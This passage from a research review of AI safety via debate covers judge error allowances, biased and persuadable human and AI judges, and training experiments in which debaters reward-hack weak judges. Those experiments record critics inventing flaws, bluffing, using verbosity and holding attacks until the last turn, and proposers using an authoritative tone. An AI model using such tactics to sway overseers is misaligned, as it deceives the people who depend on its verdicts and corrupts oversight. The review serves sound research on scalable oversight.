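Bob may have marked far too many questions to list. Irving borrows a solution from cross-examination, a debate rule that Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed in 2020 to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous language. The developers save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the main question but before the debate. Whenever a question comes up for the human, they ask Cliff whether Bob may overrule the human's answer. They reset Cliff to the saved state each time, so he can't adapt his answers to the course of the debate. They also ask him questions drawn from μ to check that he doesn't mark too many. With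 ε at 1%, he should mark no more than about ten in a thousand.

Cliff has to anticipate everything that might matter later, which could be very hard. Irving considers having Cliff build up his choices as the debate proceeds, but different branches of the argument can lead to the same question, and Irving doesn't know how to divide the allowance among the branches. He is also unsure how much of the guarantee still holds when the debaters have limited computing power, since Bob can then mark only sets of questions he can describe efficiently.

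### Ordinary questions and debated questions

The guarantee also depends on which questions μ covers. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes the natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, which is the questions trained debaters put to the judge.

People's error rate on natural questions can be very different from their error rate on the questions that come up in debates. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of natural questions, but half of the questions that come up in debates fall within that 1%, so the judge is wrong about half of the questions that decide debates. If the developers let Bob overrule 1% of debated questions, he can correct only a small part of the judge's errors, which is too little to protect against them.

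The developers could instead measure Bob's allowance against natural questions. In theory he could then mark all of the judge's errors, however often they came up. But a dishonest Bob could also mark questions that make up half or more of the debate, and most honest arguments would then fail.

Training could easily produce such a gap, because debaters win more often if they learn which questions the judge gets wrong. In the debates about primes, the judge is wrong about only one number in a thousand, but every debate between skilled players over whether the answer is 168 or 169 ends at that number. The successful lies in the handwritten digit experiment were similarly concentrated on 8 and 9.

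Developers can observe the induced distribution by recording what trained debaters ask, but they may not know the natural one. Under either distribution, the limit on the judge's error rate remains an assumption. If developers estimated the error rate on a sample of debated questions, they would have to repeat the estimate as training continued, because the debaters could move on to other questions.

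### Two objections from Wei Dai

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, asked in a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* how anyone could choose ε. Irving had said that assumptions about people should be verifiable by experiment. But measuring how often people are wrong requires knowing the right answers, and nobody knows them for many of the questions that matter.

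Irving gave two replies. In some cases, developers can get more accurate answers by spending more, for example by giving a team of experts more time. They can then compare these with the judge's usual answers. This method also requires knowing μ, which he concedes is hard. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, and then lower it a little. He admits this "isn't amazing", but expects developers will have to set many safety parameters this way.

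Comparing judges with experts reveals only the errors that experts avoid, so the measured error rate will be too low if careful experts share a moral blind spot with everyone else. Raising ε until honest arguments stop winning shows the most protection the system can provide, which may be less than the developers need. If judges are wrong about 3% of questions but honest arguments stop winning once ε exceeds 2%, the developers might choose 1.5% without being able to tell from the procedure that it is too low.

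Dai also asked what kinds of claims have arguments that survive so many errors, and offered a pessimistic analogy in which an oracle replaces the human. The oracle can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether a particular program stops, and μ gives every program equal weight. Only a tiny fraction of programs are relevant to this one. Bob can mark them all without using up his allowance, so Alice can win only if she could have proved her claim without the oracle.

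This assumes that Bob marks the questions after learning what the debate is about, and Dai asked whether that was right. The procedure with Cliff suggests that it is, because the developers save the copy after Bob has seen the question. Irving replied about choosing ε but did not address the analogy.

The analogy is most worrying if μ covers many unrelated subjects. Suppose it covers a million equally likely questions, of which 200 bear on whether a certain bridge is safe. If ε is 1%, Bob may mark 10,000 questions, so he can overrule the judge on all 200. If μ covers only those 200 questions, he may mark two. Alice can then win with five separate pieces of evidence if any three are enough to prove her claim, because Bob can reverse the judge's view of only two.

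So a narrow μ gives honest arguments a chance of winning. But the judge's error rate may be much higher on 200 questions about one bridge than on a million questions about everything, in which case the developers would need a larger ε. Nobody has shown that there is usually a μ narrow enough for honest arguments to win and an ε large enough to cover the judge's errors on it.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that a single error rate leaves out too much. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. The model can account for some of this by treating two wordings of a question as different questions. But a debater that has learned to flatter the judge would then ask questions that rarely occur in the natural distribution, so the judge's usual error rate would be little help in predicting its errors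 on them.

### Judge hacking and juries

Judge hacking is reward hacking in which a participant wins by exploiting the judge's systematic errors. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue on theoretical grounds that debates that break a claim into smaller and smaller ones are vulnerable to it. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and they call for urgent work on solutions.

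They also argue that a debate must be safe in the worst case, over all the claims an adversary could steer it toward, which is a stricter standard than a low average error rate. The judge in the prime example has an error rate of only 0.1%, but fails this standard because a debater can steer every dispute about the total to 91.

They propose a diverse jury as a remedy. If one judge wrongly thinks 91 is prime, another 119 and a third 133, the majority is still right about all three numbers. But if all three judges think 91 is prime, the majority is wrong too.

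A jury can reduce the number of errors that a debater can exploit, but it may not remove them all. Suppose three judges are each wrong about 1% of a million yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. Each judge will be wrong about 10,000 questions, but at least two of the three will be wrong about only roughly 300. A debater that can steer the debate needs to reach just one of those 300 questions.

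Developers could use both juries and Irving's rule, since juries change the judge and the rule changes the debate. A jury whose members share fewer errors would allow a smaller ε, so more of the honest arguments would survive. Voudouris and colleagues leave open how best to design the jury, including whether its members should discuss the case, how much weight to give their confidence, and whether to mix people with AI models.

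Carro and colleagues have begun to test these choices with debaters that argue for assigned claims. They acknowledge that this measures how well judges do on average, not how well judges would do against a debater free to look for the claims they judge worst.

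## How far can arguments sway judges who cannot check the answer?

Researchers can study a judge's weaknesses without training any debaters. They instruct an existing AI model to argue for a particular answer, show its argument to a judge, and see whether the judge ends up right. Because the model hasn't been trained to win over that judge, these experiments show how far ordinary arguments sway human and AI judges.

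The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. In the standard version, researchers assign the adviser the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise, so a judge who always agrees with the adviser is right 50% of the time.

In the first successful experiments, the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that people answered questions about such stories more accurately after a debate than after consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported similar results in 2024 with AI debaters. Their human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models as the judges and found that when the judge could see all the evidence, debate did not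 consistently beat asking the judge the question directly.

### Debate against a single adviser

Carro and colleagues asked 507 people about ten scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. For one question, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it only funded research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three rounds, in speeches of up to 100 words. The copy defending the false statement argued that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist", which may sound reasonable to someone who has never heard of Concorde, the supersonic airliner.

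Ninety-two people answered a question, read a debate about it and answered again. The number who were right rose from 38 to 53, or from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a single adviser instead, and the number who were right fell from 41 to 39.

The adviser corrected 41% of the people who had been wrong, slightly more than the 35% whom the debates corrected. But it also persuaded 44% of the people who had been right to give up their answer, compared with only 11% for the debates. After hearing from the adviser, people were no more accurate, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

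The benefit of debate was modest. People who began with a false belief about the whole topic, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, improved from 20% right to 44%, so most of them still chose the false statement. The debate group also started with fewer right answers than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. The groups were small, so the gap between their final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, could be chance. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

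Rahman and colleagues tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about it and 34 sceptics to judge specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim, citing sources, and the judge could question them. Judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with debate and fell from 61% to 60% with a single adviser.

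Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The adviser made people with mainstream views less accurate, from 63% to 56%, and sceptics more accurate, from 59% to 64%. Rahman and colleagues could not rule out that this difference between the groups was due to chance, but it suggests that a misleading argument about a particular claim can sway even people whose views are broadly correct.

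In the consultancy sessions, where the adviser had no opponent, advisers were also more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. They changed the judge's mind 75% of the time when the judge was wrong and they argued for the right answer, and 51% of the time when the judge was right and they argued for the wrong one.

### An adviser who is usually right

Standard consultancy may be too easy to beat because its adviser defends the wrong answer half the time, and real AI systems are not wrong that often. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. If it chooses correctly 75% of the time, a judge can reach 75% accuracy by always agreeing with it.

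In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could do better than that. They gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to an OpenAI model. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have scored higher by copying them than by trying to evaluate them.

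Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. They were more accurate than the other participants when the model was wrong, but it was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, and they were not clearly more accurate overall.

In a second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of things to check, which GPT-4 had written. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it.

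The freelancers' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after their research even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who checks one claim in the answer and finds it correct may trust the conclusion more, even though the mistake is elsewhere. Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer, and they were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored higher than any of the 106 freelancers who had seen it.

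This could affect debates too, because people overseeing an AI system will often know or guess what it would say before they hear any arguments. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using an oversight method did better than people who just consulted a modern leading model that chose its own answer. Standard consultancy is still useful for showing what happens when an adviser argues for a false answer. Khan and colleagues found that stronger advisers made judges less accurate in that setting, because the judges agreed with them more often.

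### Winning with style

If judges reward the better case, a debater should gain nothing from padding or jargon. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with four short detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other an innocent person whom many readers of the story had suspected. Each side described the scene, argued its case and gave a rebuttal. The debaters could interpret the story's facts but not invent new ones. The judges had not read the story.

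In most of the debates, one side used one of four styles, each aimed at a known bias in human judgment:

- Anchoring: it kept returning to the facts in its opening speech and fitted everything else around them.
- Verbosity: it used many more words and added another supporting reason.
- Fallacies: it relied on a faulty pattern of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- Jargon: it used legal or forensic language that added no evidence.

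Liu and colleagues gave each of four styles to the culprit's accuser in some debates and to the innocent person's accuser in others. For each of four stories, they wrote two versions of every combination and one plain debate, making 68 debates in total. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit.

The side that spoke first won 66.9% of the verdicts when it used one of the styles and 49.7% when its opponent did. Using a style therefore shifted verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, half the difference, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. Estimates for the separate styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but only about 75 people judged each style, and none of these effects was statistically significant. The verbose speeches also contained an extra reason, so their advantage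 may not come from style alone.

These debates were selected for their effect on judges, so they were not typical examples of each style. Six AI models judged every debate first, and Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated version only if it moved at least one model toward the manipulated side and moved none away, and regenerated the rest. A jargon-filled speech picked at random would probably sway judges less. But training a debater to win also selects for whatever sways a judge, and much more intensively, so the selected speeches may be a better guide than random ones to what a trained debater would do.

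First speakers won 66.9% of verdicts when they used a style, slightly less than the 70.8% they won in the 72 verdicts on plain debates. The measured advantage of the styles therefore comes entirely from debates in which the second speaker used one. The difference for first speakers may be chance, since few people judged the plain debates, but it is unclear whether the styles helped them at all.

Only about 52% of the participants named the culprit, so accusing the right person raised a debater's chance of winning by roughly 3 percentage points. Adopting one of the styles raised it by 8.6. The advantage from accusing the right person was small partly because Liu and colleagues had picked innocent suspects who looked guilty, and the estimate is very uncertain because it rests on 369 verdicts. Still, a debater rewarded for winning these debates would have had at least as much reason to work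 on its style as to pick the right suspect.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. But each story had the same speaking order in every version, so the gap could also be due to the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first being easier.

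People were poor at spotting the manipulation. After giving a verdict, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported noticing bias, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain one. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side had sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, or people who had already rejected a side may have been quicker to call it biased.

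In one story, heel marks in the carpet were the clue to who stole a necklace. Of the 34 people who said they had relied on physical evidence, 29 named the thief. Only 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons did, and several suspected a colonel because his suit had large pockets. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges toward physical evidence, although relying on it did not improve accuracy in the easiest story.

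These results are compatible with those of Carro and colleagues, who compared people's answers before and after a debate, while Liu and colleagues compared verdicts on different versions of the same debate. A debate can leave people better informed and still reward a debater for padding its speeches.

### AI models as judges

In 2026, Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, two academics in Ireland, tested how easily advocates can sway AI judges. According to Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, they gave an AI prosecutor and an AI defender real evidence from cases in England and Wales, Ireland and the United States, and varied the quality of the advocacy. Across 20 AI judges, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and 90% in the most uneven contests.

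A high win rate for strong advocates doesn't prove that the verdicts were wrong. Suttle points out that a judge should be open to persuasion, since otherwise hearing the parties would be pointless. A strong advocate may win by noticing evidence that a weak one would have missed, or by making a bad case sound good. But if the verdict depends this much on who argues, a debater can gain a lot by becoming more persuasive, whichever side it is on.

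Carro and colleagues showed AI judges the same debates that people had read, and measured whether the judges became more accurate:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among these AI judges, only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a much smaller model, were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 did about as badly with a single adviser, falling from 84% to 77%.

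In other runs, Carro and colleagues instructed the AI judges to hold a true or false belief about the topic. When assigned a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. The researchers told the judges to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if given strong enough reasons. The results may therefore reflect how models handle conflicting instructions more than how they weigh arguments.

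Rahman and colleagues had better results when they assigned personas to the judge. They gave GPT-4o the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, and told the debaters whom they were addressing. This judge was right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona.

### Why some judges gain and others lose

The judge's accuracy before the debate explains part of the difference. Let a be the share of judges who are right beforehand, c the share of wrong judges whom the debate corrects, and h the share of right judges whom it misleads. Accuracy then changes by

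(1 − a)c − ah.

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people were right 41% of the time before the debate. The debate corrected 35% of their wrong answers and reversed 11% of their right ones, so accuracy rose by 16 points. At the same rates, a group that began at 85%, about where Claude Sonnet 4 started, would lose about 4 points, because debate would correct 5% of all its answers and make 9% wrong. Debate at these rates helps only a group that starts below about 77%.

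Carro and colleagues think the relevant facts were probably in the AI judges' training data, which would explain their high starting scores. When a judge already knows the answer, a debate mainly adds a well-argued case for the wrong one. GPT-5.2 started with a high score and still improved, so it must have been harder to mislead than the human judges. Gemma's score fell far more than its starting score would predict, probably because it was too weak to evaluate the arguments.

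How much debate helps also depends on what evidence the judge can see. The AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments could not read the story, so they started near 50% accuracy and learned a lot from debaters who could quote it. Debate has a smaller advantage when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that some of the benefit came from giving the judge evidence rather than from exposing bad arguments. Quotations would help less if the judge had all the evidence but could not follow the reasoning, as may happen with a long proof or a large program. Debate can also fail when the evidence is hidden. The judges of the detective debates had not read the stories either, and they did little better than guessing.

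### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate without hidden information and against the tougher baseline of open consultancy. A proposer solved a problem and argued for its own solution. In the debates, a critic read the solution and chose whether to agree or disagree with it, so neither model had to defend an answer it judged wrong. The judge, a weaker model, saw the problem and solution and had to decide whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2.

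Elasky and colleagues scored the judges in a way that penalises automatic approval. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that were right, and R is the share of the solutions of that kind that the judge identified. The final score is the average of the two F1 values. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is 70% accurate. But its F1 is 0.82 for correct solutions and zero for incorrect ones, so it scores only 0.41.

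Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. Debate beat open consultancy in three of them, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, and made no clear difference in the other two. Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones. Replacing the critic with a second adviser did not produce the same gain on the programming tasks, so the extra computation did not explain the gain.

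In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge usually checked the solution for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just repeated the critic's opinion. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had checked the solution in 67% to 82% of the cases it judged correctly without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those it judged correctly with one.

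Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions are plausible, though, because a judge can't learn much from a critic who knows no more than it does, and a judge who repeats the critic's opinion without checking will also repeat the critic's mistakes.

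In the successful pairings, the critic's first statement produced the whole benefit. Judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. These problems may not need the step-by-step narrowing used in the debates about primes, since a single input that makes a program fail proves it wrong.

### Juries

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge debates better than individuals. After the debates, they sorted people who had read the same one into 72 groups of three. By majority vote, 43.1% of the groups were right before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence, so that one very sure judge could outvote two doubtful ones, raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

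Most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. After reading a debate, 63.0% of the people who were about to discuss their verdicts in a group were already right on their own. Weighting the votes by confidence gave the right answer in only two more groups than a simple majority did. More confident people were still right more often, with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident after a debate being right, compared with 61% of everyone.

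Discussion did not make people more accurate. After chatting in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes, 62.2% were right, about the same as before. Among people who instead discussed the debate with two AI models, the share who were right rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could be due to chance.

Each AI panel had three or seven judges, split almost evenly between those told to hold a true belief about the topic and those told to hold a false one. Increasing the number from three to seven made no reliable difference. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion lowered their accuracy from 51% to 48%, which could be chance. When the panel mixed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The mixed judges also had different personas, so the experiment does not show whether the models or the personas made the difference.

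In panels of three copies of the same model, an outnumbered judge changed its answer during the discussion 25% of the time, and 54% of the time if the panel had to reach a consensus. Judges with true beliefs gave up the right answer more often than judges with false beliefs adopted it. The pattern reversed in the mixed panels of seven, where 28% of the outnumbered judges with false beliefs switched, compared with 11% of those with true beliefs. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels, so it is unclear whether these panels need discussion at all.

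## What do AI debaters learn when they are trained to win?

Unlike a debater that only follows instructions, one trained as Irving and colleagues proposed gets feedback on whether its arguments worked. It learns to repeat whatever wins, which could be sound argument or anything else the judge rewards.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes an early experiment that used multiple-choice questions about short stories. One debater always defended the right answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one, and the judge could read only the passages of the story that they quoted. Judges became more accurate as training made the debaters better at winning. But because the researchers assigned the answers, the experiment couldn't show whether such training makes a model choose better answers itself.

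### The training loop

Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training a model on an AI judge's verdicts.) Each debate is about a competition maths problem:

1. The proposer thinks in private, then writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the solution, thinks in private, and writes a short critique.
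3. The judge reads both and votes on whether the proposer's final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
4. If a share r of the votes favours the proposer, the proposer earns r and the critic earns 1 − r.

With six votes out of eight, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model plays both roles under different instructions, so training adjusts the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) for both. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never update. It solves about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The debating model starts slightly below that level but soon overtakes the judge, much as a new AI system might overtake the older one that supervises it.

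The researchers kept the correct answers out of the training and used them only to measure the results. For comparison, they also trained the same model on the judge's verdict alone, without a critic, and on the correct answers, without a judge.

### What the critic changed

Kenton and colleagues needed a measure of how well the judge's verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

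(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of them along with 10 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.63. Now suppose the model learns to write more convincingly without solving more problems, and the judge accepts 69 right solutions and 25 wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.94, while the coefficient falls to 0.29.

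Training without a critic had the same result. The reward kept rising as the coefficient fell, but accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, as scores did in Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models. The model came to rely on unjustified shortcuts, an authoritative tone and commentary that imitated the evaluation. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated the model's reasoning.

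With a critic, the coefficient held steady for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers.

Debate's gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than the lack of a decline afterwards. They could identify the baseline's peak only because they had the correct answers. A developer without those answers would see the reward rising and keep training past the peak. The gain is fairly secure, but the researchers' estimate of a 99.87% chance that debate has the higher peak is too high, because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate also took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the model to write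 solutions.

A side experiment suggests why models learn to fool judges so readily. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems. The model trained on true answers then did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones, while models trained on the judge's verdicts showed a much smaller difference in reward. The researchers suggest that a judge's exploitable errors are similar across problems, whereas each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. This fits Yue and Vance's finding that a judge's errors about a whole kind of question carry over to new questions. A few exploitable problems could therefore teach a model a habit that it also uses on other problems.

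In another test, the incentives overrode an instruction. The researchers told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers, but after training it ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. This was a mild test, because an instruction is much easier to unlearn than a habit from earlier training.

### Weaker judges

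Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the model learned to fool this judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer reply to the critic helped more. With the reply, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge with a critique alone. The reply made no difference for the normal judge.

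Elasky and colleagues had found that replies added little when the debaters weren't being trained. In their post about that work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they caution that replies might still be useful in training, and the result with the weakened judge supports this. However, the replies were not especially good arguments. The critic often bluffed about what the solution contained, and the proposer answered with emphatic accusations. Even so, the judge focused more on mathematical details when it saw both.

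According to the DeepMind paper, reward hacking is worst when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asks whether reward hacking depends on this gap or only on the judge's quality. Kenton and colleagues' experiment can't separate the two, because turning off a judge's reasoning both makes it a worse judge and widens the gap.

Wang trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve school maths problems without a critic. Across 12 pairings of a model with a judge, accuracy never rose by more than 4 points on average, while the judges accepted more and more answers. In the worst pairing, accuracy fell from 33% to 2% as the judge's acceptance rate rose from 62% to 100%. A typical accepted solution correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then wrongly gave the total as 31.

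In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less by the end of it. A judge's size didn't reliably predict how often it was fooled. Late in training, three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from different developers, accepted 47%, 76% and 89% of the smaller model's wrong answers.

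Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and in all but one the judge was at least as large as the model. The smaller model also made no clear progress when Wang trained it on true answers, so the judges may not be the reason its accuracy stayed flat. The larger model improved by 5.4 points when trained on true answers. Wang's results are a reason to test a judge directly instead of assuming a larger one is safe.

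### When the critic wins too easily

The critiques in the DeepMind experiment had to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the critic lost reward for exceeding the limit. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length, and accuracy collapsed.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues' detective debates had suggested that verbosity can sway people. Here, debaters learned to be verbose during training without being asked to. Kenton and colleagues conclude that "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. So the evidence that debate reduces reward hacking applies only to debate with short critiques.

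Training works only if the proposer sometimes wins. If it writes several solutions to a problem and the judge prefers the critic every time, every solution gets zero reward, whether right or wrong, so training doesn't favor the right ones. Training in the critic's role still changes the weights the two roles share, which may make the solutions worse.

Keeping critiques short prevents this, but a critic limited to 100 words can't explain an error that takes 300, and the judge may then accept the wrong answer. Emphatic language still appeared at 150 words, although the proposer's accuracy did not fall.

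Even within the limits, some of the critic's speeches pointed to real gaps in the solution, and others complained about ambiguities in the problem's wording. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions in some runs and to argue against them in others, but it ended up behaving the same way in both.

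### Better answers and worse verdicts

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, training a proposer and critic on maths problems with a Qwen3 model in both roles and a much smaller Llama model as the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, ending between those of a model trained without a critic and a model trained on true answers. But the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more right answers.

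These results seem to contradict each other, because the proposer was learning from a judge that was getting worse. But what matters to the proposer is how much more it earns for a right answer than for a wrong one. Let a be the share of right solutions that the judge accepts and b the share of wrong ones. Being right is worth

a − b

to the proposer on average. Suppose a is 90% and b is 50% at first, and the critic's attacks reduce them to 50% and 10%. The difference is 40 points in both cases, so the proposer has the same incentive to be right. If 80% of its solutions are right, however, the share of correct verdicts drops from 82% to 58%.

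A bias that lowers the chances of right and wrong solutions equally doesn't change the proposer's incentive to give right ones. That incentive is in danger when the attacks work so well that both chances are near zero, or when they work better against right solutions than wrong ones. Neither had happened with Wells and colleagues' judge by the end of training, but they show only one run of each method, so we don't know how reliably the proposer improves.

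The critic's reward is 1 − r, where r is the probability that the judge accepts the solution, so the critic gains by lowering r even when the solution is right. Suppose that the judge would accept a right solution with probability 95% if the critic agreed with it. The critic would then earn 0.05, but it could earn 0.40 by inventing a flaw that lowered the probability to 60%. Only the judge's ability to tell real flaws from invented ones limits this incentive. Elasky and colleagues let the critic in their experiments agree with the solution, but they did not train it to win.

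The critic also had the last word. In the longer version of Wells and colleagues' debates, where each side spoke twice, it learned to hold back its attack until its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides make their final statements at the same time, or penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an attack is baseless. The DeepMind researchers report that the critic has a related advantage even in a single exchange, because it can tailor its critique to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that withstands any critique.

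One remedy would be to reward the critic for bringing the judge to the right verdict, though this requires an answer key. Kenton and colleagues tried it. When they rewarded the critic for assessing solutions accurately itself, it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it made slow progress. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade. So a critic may fail to convince the judge of the right answer even when it can identify that answer and is rewarded for getting it across.

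Several differences could explain why the judge's verdicts stayed informative in DeepMind's experiment but not in the other one. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word). When most solutions are right, a critic has few real errors to find, so it mostly practises inventing errors. DeepMind's critiques were also probably much shorter. But the models and judges differed too, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

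### Is a dishonest critic a problem?

In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their team argue that the critic's honesty matters little because developers keep only the proposer's first answer after training. The critic resembles a defence lawyer, who makes the strongest case whatever the truth. If a solution survives even dishonest attacks, the developers can be more confident in it.

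The comparison works best if real flaws make the strongest case, but the team admits that its critic also made superficial attempts to impress the judge. The proposer and the critic are also one model, so developers can't discard the critic, although the argument assumes they can. They can discard its speeches, but the weights they deploy as the proposer are the ones that learned to bluff as the critic. The experiment measured accuracy and the judge's performance, not whether dishonesty spread from one role to the other. Training separate models would avoid this but would take twice the memory.

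### Does the critic need training?

Training a critic is expensive and, as these experiments show, risky. A developer could instead instruct an ordinary model to find flaws. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), a team led by the research group Arcadia Alignment, studied this option by selecting among existing speeches instead of training a model.

For each question, a model such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some versions, 20 replies to each critique. This came to more than 50,000 speeches for one question, at a cost of about $500. A weaker judge scored every combination. If J(s, c) is the judge's score for solution s after critique c, then in the ideal version the proposer picks the solution that achieves

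max over s of [min over c of J(s, c)],

meaning the one that looks best after the critique that damages it most. By choosing the best of up to 20 solutions and the most damaging of up to 10 critiques, the researchers could strengthen the proposer and the critic separately.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. When a critique was added, selection made them more accurate. It made almost no difference whether the critique was a typical one or the most damaging of ten, and the same was true for visual puzzles and formal proofs. Replies from the proposer improved accuracy on the programs and puzzles but reduced it on the proofs.

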